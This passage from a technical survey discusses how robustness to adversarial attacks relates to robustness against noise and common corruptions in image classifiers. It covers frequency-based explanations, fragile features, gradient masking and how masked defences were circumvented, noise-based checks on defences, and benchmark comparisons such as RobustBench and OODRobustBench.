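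Yin and colleagues tested the account more directly by placing a filter in front of a network during both training and testing. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies and forces the network to use coarse patterns. Their high-pass filter was much milder, removing only a thin band that includes the lowest frequencies.

| Data and corruption | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
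| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet, fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter produced the same pattern as adversarial training, with a large gain in accuracy on glass blur and losses on fog and contrast, although the network was trained without attacks or noise. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter improved accuracy on fog and contrast. These results are better evidence than a comparison of training methods, because a filter changes little besides which frequencies a network can use.

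However, if training on high-frequency damage protects against such damage, training on low-frequency damage should protect against fog, and in one test it did not. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies with little harm but not low ones, because photographs carry so much of their information at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that real fog has a coherent structure, while fog noise combines the same waves at random.

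Frequency may also explain only part of the accuracy lost when contrast is reduced. Lower contrast weakens every pattern in a picture, coarse or fine, so a network that has learned to treat faint patterns as noise might disregard much of what is left. That would fit the especially poor results of the noise-trained networks, but the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

Networks can become more robust without these losses. AutoAugment, a training method that applies a varied mix of image transformations, reached 94.6% accuracy on fog and 95.3% on contrast, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. It improved on ordinary training for every CIFAR-10-C corruption except pixelation, but the network was still worse than the ordinarily trained one at some individual frequencies.

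Networks differ in which frequencies they are most sensitive to. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) calculated this sensitivity from the gradient, which describes how a network's output responds to small changes in each pixel value. The frequencies depended on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. Adding a term to the training objective to change them improved accuracy on robustness tests.

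### Does one kind of robustness carry over to the other?

Adversarial training helps on some corruptions and hurts on others, so whether it helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0% but worsened the benchmark's standard score, the mean corruption error, from 100 to 108. This score divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's, then averages the ratios. On fog, the ordinary network's error rate is only 10%, so the adversarially trained network's 27% counts as a ratio of 2.7 and outweighs larger gains on other corruptions.

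Averaging also explains why Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, and tested them on ten common changes, including noise, blur, loss of contrast, rotation and covering part of the picture. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on unaltered ones. The ordinary network averaged 0.85, and four adversarially trained networks averaged 0.84 or 0.85.

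The individual scores changed much more than their average. Training on PGD attacks raised the score for noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94, but lowered it for contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, for brightness from 0.94 to 0.87 and for shifts of the picture from 0.89 to 0.81. The scores of the other three adversarially trained networks changed in the same directions. If the two kinds of robustness were independent, adversarial training would leave each score roughly unchanged. Its effects are strong but happen to cancel in this selection of image changes, and a test set with more kinds of noise would have given a positive average.

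The reverse experiment by Laugros and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Training on all ten changes raised the average score from 0.85 to 0.97, but the score under PGD attacks rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. This is probably partly due to the size of the attacks, which could change each pixel value by between 0.005 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary network scores almost zero at these sizes, so a moderate increase in the distance to the nearest error would not show in the score.

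Gaussian augmentation does help against much smaller attacks. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attacks of up to 0.001 per pixel value from 18.1% to 28.1%. The study mainly aimed to improve noise training. It started from a network already trained on ImageNet, added noise to only half of each training batch, and searched for the best noise level, which was σ = 0.5. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4% on ImageNet-C and from 42.3% to 47.1% on its non-noise corruptions, while accuracy on clean pictures barely changed.

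Apart from noise, accuracy improved mostly on corruptions that damage fine detail. It rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur and from 45% to 55% on pixelation, while it fell from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast. These results fit the frequency account better than the headline figure suggests. The researchers used the compressed files, which make noise training look less harmful, so the training may have reduced accuracy on fog and contrast more than these numbers show. Adding pictures repainted in random artistic styles to the training set raised accuracy to 57% on fog and 53% on contrast, which again suggests that varied training can avoid the losses.

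The same study's results are much less favourable to adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 4.6% on fog and 9.3% on contrast in ImageNet tests, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for an ordinary network. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% over all corruptions, ten points below the ordinary network. But it also labelled only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary network. Under corruption, it kept 48% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 52%. Worse recognition in general therefore explains most of the ten-point gap, but not the ResNet-152's collapse on fog, where it kept less than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

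Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested whether adversarial training against smaller attacks could avoid this drawback. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, they noted that earlier comparisons had used networks trained against attacks of a size chosen for security tests. They varied the size and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training of a ResNet-18 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
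|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value | 73.8% |
| Attacks of up to 1/255 per pixel value | 82.7% |
| l2 attacks, with the best size | 83.4% |

Training with attacks of the usual size doesn't improve accuracy on corrupted pictures, while training with attacks one-eighth that size improves it by eight points. Larger attacks during training lower accuracy on clean pictures, and accuracy on corrupted pictures falls with it. The network that best resists attacks is therefore not the most accurate on corrupted pictures. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best attack size raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%, so the large gain may be specific to small pictures.

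Tuning the attack size reduces the side effects of adversarial training. Training with the best l2 attack size raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for all four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Gaussian augmentation lowered it for weather and digital damage. But accuracy on fog and on contrast fell under every method that Kireev and colleagues compared, including the mildest adversarial training.

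They also found a flaw in the usual way of training on noise. A network trained only on images with noise at σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss near that noise level and did worse even on weaker noise. Noisy copies of an image lie near the surface of a sphere centred on it, so low average loss there doesn't guarantee low loss inside the sphere. Adding noise to only half of each batch raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, more than adversarial training achieved. Some of the apparent advantage of adversarial training over noise training therefore comes from how researchers mixed the noise into the data.

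In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) repaired networks for one corruption at a time by training them on that corruption to attend to the same parts of clean and corrupted pictures. They report that a repair rarely harmed accuracy on other corruptions. If so, the losses on fog come from what training on noise and attacks makes a network ignore, and other ways of gaining robustness need not cause them.

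### Predictive but fragile features

The frequency account describes what training changes but leaves open why an ordinary network relies on fine detail. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that this detail helps predict the class. Some predictive patterns in photographs, such as the shape of an ear, survive small changes to the picture. Others are genuinely predictive too, but a tiny change can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds. An adversarial example then works by adding fragile patterns that predict the wrong class.

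Their key experiment started with ordinary training photographs. For each one, they chose a wrong class, computed a small change that made a network give that answer, and relabelled the altered photograph to match. To a person, the new pictures look mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. They then trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

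The small adversarial changes must contain patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs, because the new network would have learned nothing useful from meaningless quirks of another network. On CIFAR-10, it labelled 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly when the wrong classes were random. In a stricter version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible objects would have given wrong answers on the test. The new network still labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

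Reliance on fragile features can also explain errors in noise. An attacker can reverse a faint feature with a small, precisely aligned change, while random noise must be much larger to mask it. The same reliance would then bring the boundary close to the image and cause errors in noise, which makes it a candidate for the common cause that the geometry doesn't identify. The superposition account instead places the weakness in how a network stores its features.

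Yin and colleagues found that networks can classify images using patterns people cannot see. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures that had been high-pass filtered so severely that they looked blank grey, and the networks still labelled about half of them correctly. With severe low-pass filtering, which leaves only blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. They think the invisible high-frequency patterns are probably related to the features in the relabelling experiment.

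Some researchers who study distribution shift saw the fragile-features view as a special case of an idea their field already accepted, that networks rely on superficial patterns in the training data and fail when an attack, noise or weather changes those patterns. On this view, accuracy on low-frequency corruptions falls after adversarial training because the training replaces one set of superficial patterns with another and does not make the network generally robust.

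Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result and agreed that small changes to pixel values are only a fraction of the changes that matter, but they disputed that everyone already held this view. They replied that most researchers had treated errors in noise as a defect, such as a boundary too close to the data, that better networks would eventually fix. But if networks rely on fragile features, a network that becomes more accurate by using more of them may not become more robust.

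The two sides disagree mostly about novelty and emphasis. Both accept that networks use patterns that predict the class but are easily disrupted, and that this could cause errors on noisy images. Neither side establishes how much of the error rate on noisy images these patterns account for.

Fragile features also occur at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that the changes PGD makes to images were spread over all frequencies when it attacked an ordinary network, and were mostly low-frequency when it attacked an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker limited to coarse patterns would still find errors easily. Defences that remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, should therefore not be expected to stop attacks. The low-pass filter improved accuracy on blur and, to a lesser extent, on noise, but reliance on fine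 detail cannot be the whole cause of adversarial examples.

In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training pictures that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses, then trained new networks on them in the ordinary way. These networks gained some resistance to attacks without being trained on any. Because only the available features differed, this experiment comes closer to isolating a cause. One could test whether fragile features are a common cause by measuring how often such networks err in noise and whether the flat-boundary formula still links that rate to the distance to the nearest error.

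### Robust features inside the network

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for fragile features in a network's internal layers. They call a feature robust if it changes little relative to the change in the picture. In a ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell steadily from the early layers to the deep ones, under both Gaussian noise and fog. The researchers then switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the channels in the first stage, and trained a new final layer on clean pictures. Networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy under corruption.

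This intervention supports the idea that fragile features cause errors on corrupted pictures. It provides less evidence about attacks, because the researchers selected channels by their stability under corruption, and a channel that is stable in fog may still be easy for an attacker to manipulate.

The fragility also seems to grow during training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a network's early layers responded most similarly to clean and corrupted pictures soon after training began, and the similarity then declined. Freezing those layers early in training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting them to an earlier state raised it to 43.1%. Earlier research found that networks learn coarse patterns first and use finer ones later, which would explain the decline if the later patterns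 are the fragile ones. Early layers seem to account for only part of the problem, since the gain was only three or four points.

Preble and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that natural changes differ from one another. They added shaped noise to a layer of a small network. When they shaped the noise to match the disturbance used in the test, it helped against most natural changes as well as attacks. Accuracy rose from 30% to 64% on motion blur, from 28% to 63% on rotated pictures, and from 23% to 49% on pictures with reduced contrast.

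When noise was shaped by one disturbance and tested on another, the shapes taken from three attacks that use the network's gradients were practically interchangeable. Among natural changes, a mismatched shape usually gave little or no benefit. The exceptions were pairs with an obvious resemblance, such as Gaussian and impulse noise, or snow and increased brightness.

Blur, rotation and loss of contrast thus each appear to disturb their own directions inside this network, while attacks and Gaussian noise share many. This matches the training experiments, where adversarial training helps reliably against noise but only partly against other corruptions. The transfer tests used only Fashion-MNIST. Preble and colleagues also tried shaped noise in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where it again improved robustness to attacks, but they did not test whether the shapes carried over from one disturbance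 to another.

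## What the link implies for testing adversarial defences

Ford and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose defences report accuracy on shifted data, such as noisy images and the common corruptions in ImageNet-C, as well as accuracy under attack. Few defence papers did so in 2019.

One reason to test defences in noise is that it only requires adding noise to the test pictures and counting mistakes, whereas measuring adversarial robustness exactly means solving an NP-hard problem, one with no known efficient algorithm, for every picture. Among hundreds of defence papers, Ford and colleagues knew of only one, by Mądry and colleagues, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. They also found that defences already broken by better attacks gave no benefit in noise, so a noise test could have exposed them early. Testing on a varied set of corruptions can reveal further weaknesses,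 such as lower accuracy on fog and contrast changes after adversarial training.

Their other reason is that a network that still fails in average conditions cannot be secure in the worst case. An attacker doesn't need to find the nearest error if ordinary errors are common. If a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, someone who submits 69 random copies has an even chance of fooling it at least once, without knowing anything about the network.

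### Stopping an attack without moving the errors

PGD uses the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel value. Suppose a defence rounds every value to one of eight levels before passing the picture to the network. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. A masked network can score well against PGD even though the nearest error may be about as close as before, since a change that pushes enough values past a rounding threshold still switches the label.

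Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design. Some included a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others altered the picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. A few processed the picture through a long loop, which made the gradient vanish or explode.

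The researchers found a way around each obstacle. Many defences clean up a picture x with a step g and then classify the result with a network f. Since g(x) looks much like x, the attacker can run g as usual to get the label but treat g as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient, which is then just the gradient of f at g(x). This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough to find an error over many steps. Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Against defences that use loops, the attacker searches only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged, so there is no need to compute a gradient through the loop.

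With these methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, at the attack sizes for which the original papers claimed robustness. Accuracy fell to 0% for two ImageNet defences, one based on transformations such as JPEG compression and the other on random resizing and padding. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy and showed no signs of masking.

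Masking often leaves traces in a defence's results. A single-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without access to the network may beat one with full access. Attacks may fail on some pictures even when they can change them without limit, or may become no more successful as the limit rises. Random sampling may also find errors within a distance where the gradient attack found none. Athalye and colleagues warned that these five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that some masked defences don't show the signs. They focused mainly on defences that inject random noise into the network.

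### The noise check

A test in random noise needs no gradient, so masking cannot distort it. Ford and colleagues measured the accuracy of several broken ImageNet defences in Gaussian noise of increasing strength, with ten trials at each level:

- bit-depth reduction, which rounds the pixel values
- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail
- pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with others from nearby
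- total variance minimization, which rebuilds a smoother picture
- a denoising network guided by the classifier's internal features
- random resizing and padding

None of the defences improved accuracy in noise. This is surprising for the ones that smooth or denoise the picture, since one might expect them to help with noise even if they failed against attacks.

Under the flat-boundary formula, a defence that doubled every image's distance to the boundary would make the network as accurate at σ = 0.2 as it had been at σ = 0.1. If a paper reports a large gain in distance but accuracy in noise does not change, either the defence has made the boundary far from flat or the attack used to measure distance has missed nearby errors. Given how many defences have failed, a weak attack is the first thing to suspect.

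Failing the noise check is only a reason to suspect a defence. The adversarially trained MNIST network would have failed because it does worse than an ordinary network in noise, yet its robustness to small changes to every pixel, measured in the l-infinity norm, is real.

Passing a noise test proves less than failing one. The test measures how much of the space around an image is filled with errors, so it can miss a narrow region of errors that almost touches the image. If the noise is too weak, it can also miss a flat decision boundary. A network trained on Gaussian noise also has an advantage when tested on Gaussian noise. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) suggests reducing this advantage by keeping whole families of image changes out of training and using them only for testing.

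The evidence for the check is also weaker than the clean result suggests. Ford and colleagues already knew which defences had failed, and all of those were ImageNet defences, whereas the adversarially trained network that did improve in noise was trained on CIFAR-10. They had no working ImageNet defence of that kind to test, so their results don't show how often the check would wrongly cast doubt on one. Its main appeal is that it takes so little effort. If a defence fails the check, the next step is an attack designed for that defence, as in the work of Athalye and colleagues.

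### Two versions of the same benchmark

The JPEG compression of the public ImageNet-C files, which makes noise training look less harmful in fog, can also mislead anyone who runs this check. Ford and colleagues tested their noise-trained ImageNet network on the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the released files. For one picture, the network's label changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

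Averaged over all five severities, the compressed files hide most of the benefit of noise training.

| Corruption | Ordinary network, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary network, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | 34.7% | 37.7% |

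Training on noise raises accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points when the test noise is added in memory, but by only 3 to 5 points when the noisy images are loaded from JPEG files. A researcher who used the files could easily conclude that training on noise barely helps against noise, and might dismiss a sound defence for the same reason. The gap probably arises because JPEG compresses a picture in small blocks, which makes the noise in neighbouring pixels related, whereas the network had trained on independent noise in every pixel.

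CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files store uncompressed pixel values. For ImageNet, results from the two versions are not comparable, so a paper has to state which one it used. Ford and colleagues note that earlier work, including the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported results on the compressed files.

### What comparisons of many networks show

Testing has become more standardized since 2019. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public leaderboards and tested networks with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the pictures for which the earlier attacks failed. The rules exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization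 loop on every input. These are largely the designs that produced masking in the 2018 defences.

By 2021 the project had more than 120 evaluations. The leading CIFAR-10 network at that time correctly labelled 92.23% of unaltered pictures and 66.56% of pictures attacked with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a later table in which the top network scores 70.7% under attack.

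Croce and colleagues rank networks for common corruptions on a separate leaderboard, so a network can do well there without being tested against attacks. Li and colleagues attacked two leading entries from that leaderboard, CARD-Deck and PLAT. PLAT comes from Kireev and colleagues' work on mild adversarial training. The table compares these two entries with two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. "Shifted" pictures include the 15 common corruptions and four alternative test sets with the same classes, and the two groups are weighted equally.

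| Network | Unaltered | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training, small network | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Best network under attack | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |

High accuracy on corrupted images evidently doesn't protect a network against adversarial attacks of the usual size. This is compatible with a flat decision boundary, because such attacks can move an image well past the boundary even when random noise very rarely causes errors. Smaller attacks might show a difference between networks that are accurate on corrupted images and ordinary ones.

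The full study covers 706 networks, 187 from earlier publications and the rest trained by the researchers. They ran about 60,700 evaluations, including attacks on both ordinary and shifted pictures. Accuracy under attack was lower on the shifted pictures, by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against l-infinity attacks, 20 points for those trained against l2 attacks, and 27 points on ImageNet.

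A network's accuracy under attack on ordinary pictures was a good predictor of its accuracy under attack on shifted ones. For most shifts, a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation between networks. The fit was worse for noise, fog and contrast, and worsened further when the researchers excluded the weaker networks. A trend that holds across good and bad networks can therefore be a poor guide to choosing among the best. Croce and colleagues had earlier found a linear trend, but Li and colleagues point out on the project's website that it was based on 39 networks of similar design and three CIFAR-10 shifts.

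For the advice to report both kinds of accuracy, another comparison matters more. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between accuracy under attack on ordinary pictures and plain accuracy on shifted pictures. Two of the published networks, for example, scored 66.7% and 66.2% under attack but 74.8% and 70.6% on shifted pictures without an attack. One number cannot stand in for the other. (Nearly all the networks in this comparison had some adversarial training, so it does not show whether adversarial training itself changes accuracy on corrupted pictures.)

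Attacking noisy pictures can also reveal failures that testing noise and attacks separately would miss. Adding Gaussian noise lowered accuracy under attack by 9 points on average, but by 46 points for HAT, a variant of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy on clean pictures. Across all the shifts and unfamiliar attacks combined, HAT dropped from 22nd place to 57th. Li and colleagues saw milder drops in networks trained with some advanced forms of data augmentation, and leave the general cause open.

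For l2 attacks, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at σ = 0.1, half of an image's noisy copies can withstand every change of length 0.5 only if the network mislabels at most about 3 in 10 million copies.

Li and colleagues also extended their trend lines to a hypothetical network that never fails under attack on ordinary pictures. They predicted that it would keep only 66% accuracy under attack on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures and 43% on shifted ImageNet pictures. For ImageNet, ten more points of accuracy under attack on ordinary pictures come with only about one more point on foggy ones. The exact limits are speculative, since no network is close to perfect and the trends may not stay linear. But the trends suggest that better scores on the usual test will not by themselves solve the problem with fog.

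### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Some 2026 papers, including those by Preble and colleagues and by Stevinson and colleagues, report results for attacks and natural damage side by side. Results for unaltered pictures are also needed. In the experiment with narrow layers by Stevinson and colleagues, accuracy on corrupted pictures fell sharply, but only in proportion to accuracy on unaltered ones.

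Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, build this comparison into their measure. They fit a curve β that predicts a network's accuracy on a shifted test set from its accuracy on the standard one, using 78 ordinary networks. The effective robustness of a network f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set. A network with ρ = 0 does as well under the shift as its ordinary accuracy predicts. The researchers also compare each network's acc₂ with that of the same network without the special training, because an intervention can raise ρ while making the network worse on both test sets.

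One study tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The most important natural shift was ImageNetV2, which repeats the procedure behind the ImageNet test set with new photographs. For the ordinary networks, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. For the others, the study compared effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks.

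This limits how well a good ImageNet-C score can predict performance on new photographs. But the correlations were low partly because there was little effective robustness to predict. Even the best of the highly accurate networks did only one or two points better on ImageNetV2 than expected, and all of them had trained on much more data. Averaging over many corruptions may also hide the ones that predict well. Robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur predicted robustness to natural shifts between datasets better than most, although training on these corruptions did not make networks substantially more robust to those shifts.

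Adversarial training helped with one kind of natural change. Taori and colleagues used sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people and counted a network as wrong if it failed on any frame in a set. On two such collections, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. This makes sense geometrically, because the differences between neighbouring frames are small and a more distant boundary protects against small changes in many directions. The networks were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these sets than comparable networks without adversarial training, because they recognised fewer objects to begin with.

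On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. So adversarial training can help, hurt or make little difference under natural shift, depending on the shift.

A January 2026 study offers a simple model of why the sign varies. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, consider data with two features. A core feature always matches the label, as a bird's body does in a dataset of land birds and water birds. A spurious feature, such as the background, matches it only most of the time. Each feature forms two Gaussian clouds, one per value, and its separability m is the squared distance from the midpoint to either cloud's centre, measured relative to the clouds' spread.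 If a linear classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight τ, its accuracy is

Φ((m₁ ± τm₂)/√(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

with a plus sign for examples whose background matches the label and a minus sign for the rest.

When m₁ = m₂ = 4, a classifier that ignores the background is 97.7% accurate on every group. Using the background with τ = 0.5 raises accuracy to 99.6% on typical examples but lowers it to 81.4% on atypical ones. If 95% of the training examples are typical, this raises accuracy on the training distribution to 98.7%, so training favours using the background. But accuracy on a balanced test set drops to 90.5%.

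Wang and colleagues then test whether adversarial perturbations strengthen or weaken a classifier's reliance on the background. They fit a classifier to clean data, shift every training example in the direction that most reduces that classifier's margin, and fit a second classifier to the shifted data. In many cases this increased reliance on the spurious feature, as earlier work on adversarial training had found. But l-infinity perturbations reduced it when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when the correlation was very strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. A plausible reason is that shifting every value by the same amount damages the weaker feature more, so the classifier relies more on the other one.

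Experiments with ordinary step-by-step adversarial training confirmed the pattern, but they used synthetic Gaussian data rather than photographs. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which features are easier to separate, so we can't use the model to predict how a particular defence will do under a particular shift. This is a reason to test each defence on several shifts.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

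In the usual attack test, the attacker starts with a random picture and can change it only within a strict limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers face those rules and could not find a convincing one. Spammers design their images from scratch. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign needs no knowledge of machine learning, since they can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

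In their even simpler "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mislabels 12.7% of ordinary test pictures, compared with about 5% for an ordinary network, so the defence reduces the average number of attempts this attacker needs from about 20 to about 8.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network with changes of any size that left the digit readable. When they changed only background pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It found an error within six attempts half the time, using no information about the network's weights or training data.

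Li and colleagues provide broader evidence that robustness to small changes is specific to the kind of change. Accuracy under the usual attacks predicted accuracy fairly well under larger attacks of the same kind and under attacks in a different norm. But for CIFAR-10 networks trained against l-infinity attacks, it had almost no relation to accuracy under an attack that warps the picture by moving its pixels, or under one that limits the change by a measure of perceived similarity. It did predict accuracy well under an attack on colours. One network ranked 70th under the usual attacks but third once the researchers included the unfamiliar attacks and the shifted pictures.

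There is still a good case for keeping worst-case tests. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gilmer, argues in a dissenting view within it that what matters in most cases is whether attackers can find errors that are easy to locate, work repeatedly and carry over to other networks, rather than the volume of the error set. The fast gradient sign method computes one specific point for each image. Together these points have no volume, so random noise would never land exactly on them, yet most of them fool an undefended network. A test that only samples noise would give far too little weight to such a predictable weakness.

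How much accuracy to give up for protection depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels 95% of normal pictures correctly and fails on every attacked one, while the adversarially trained network is right on 87.3% of normal pictures and 47% of attacked ones. The trained network makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supply more than about 14% of the pictures. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a defence could be justified at a much lower rate of attack if the system guards something valuable.

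Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails the standard test of small changes is still vulnerable to any such attacker who can find its errors. Noise and corruption tests cover the many attackers who cannot compute a gradient and try changes until one works.
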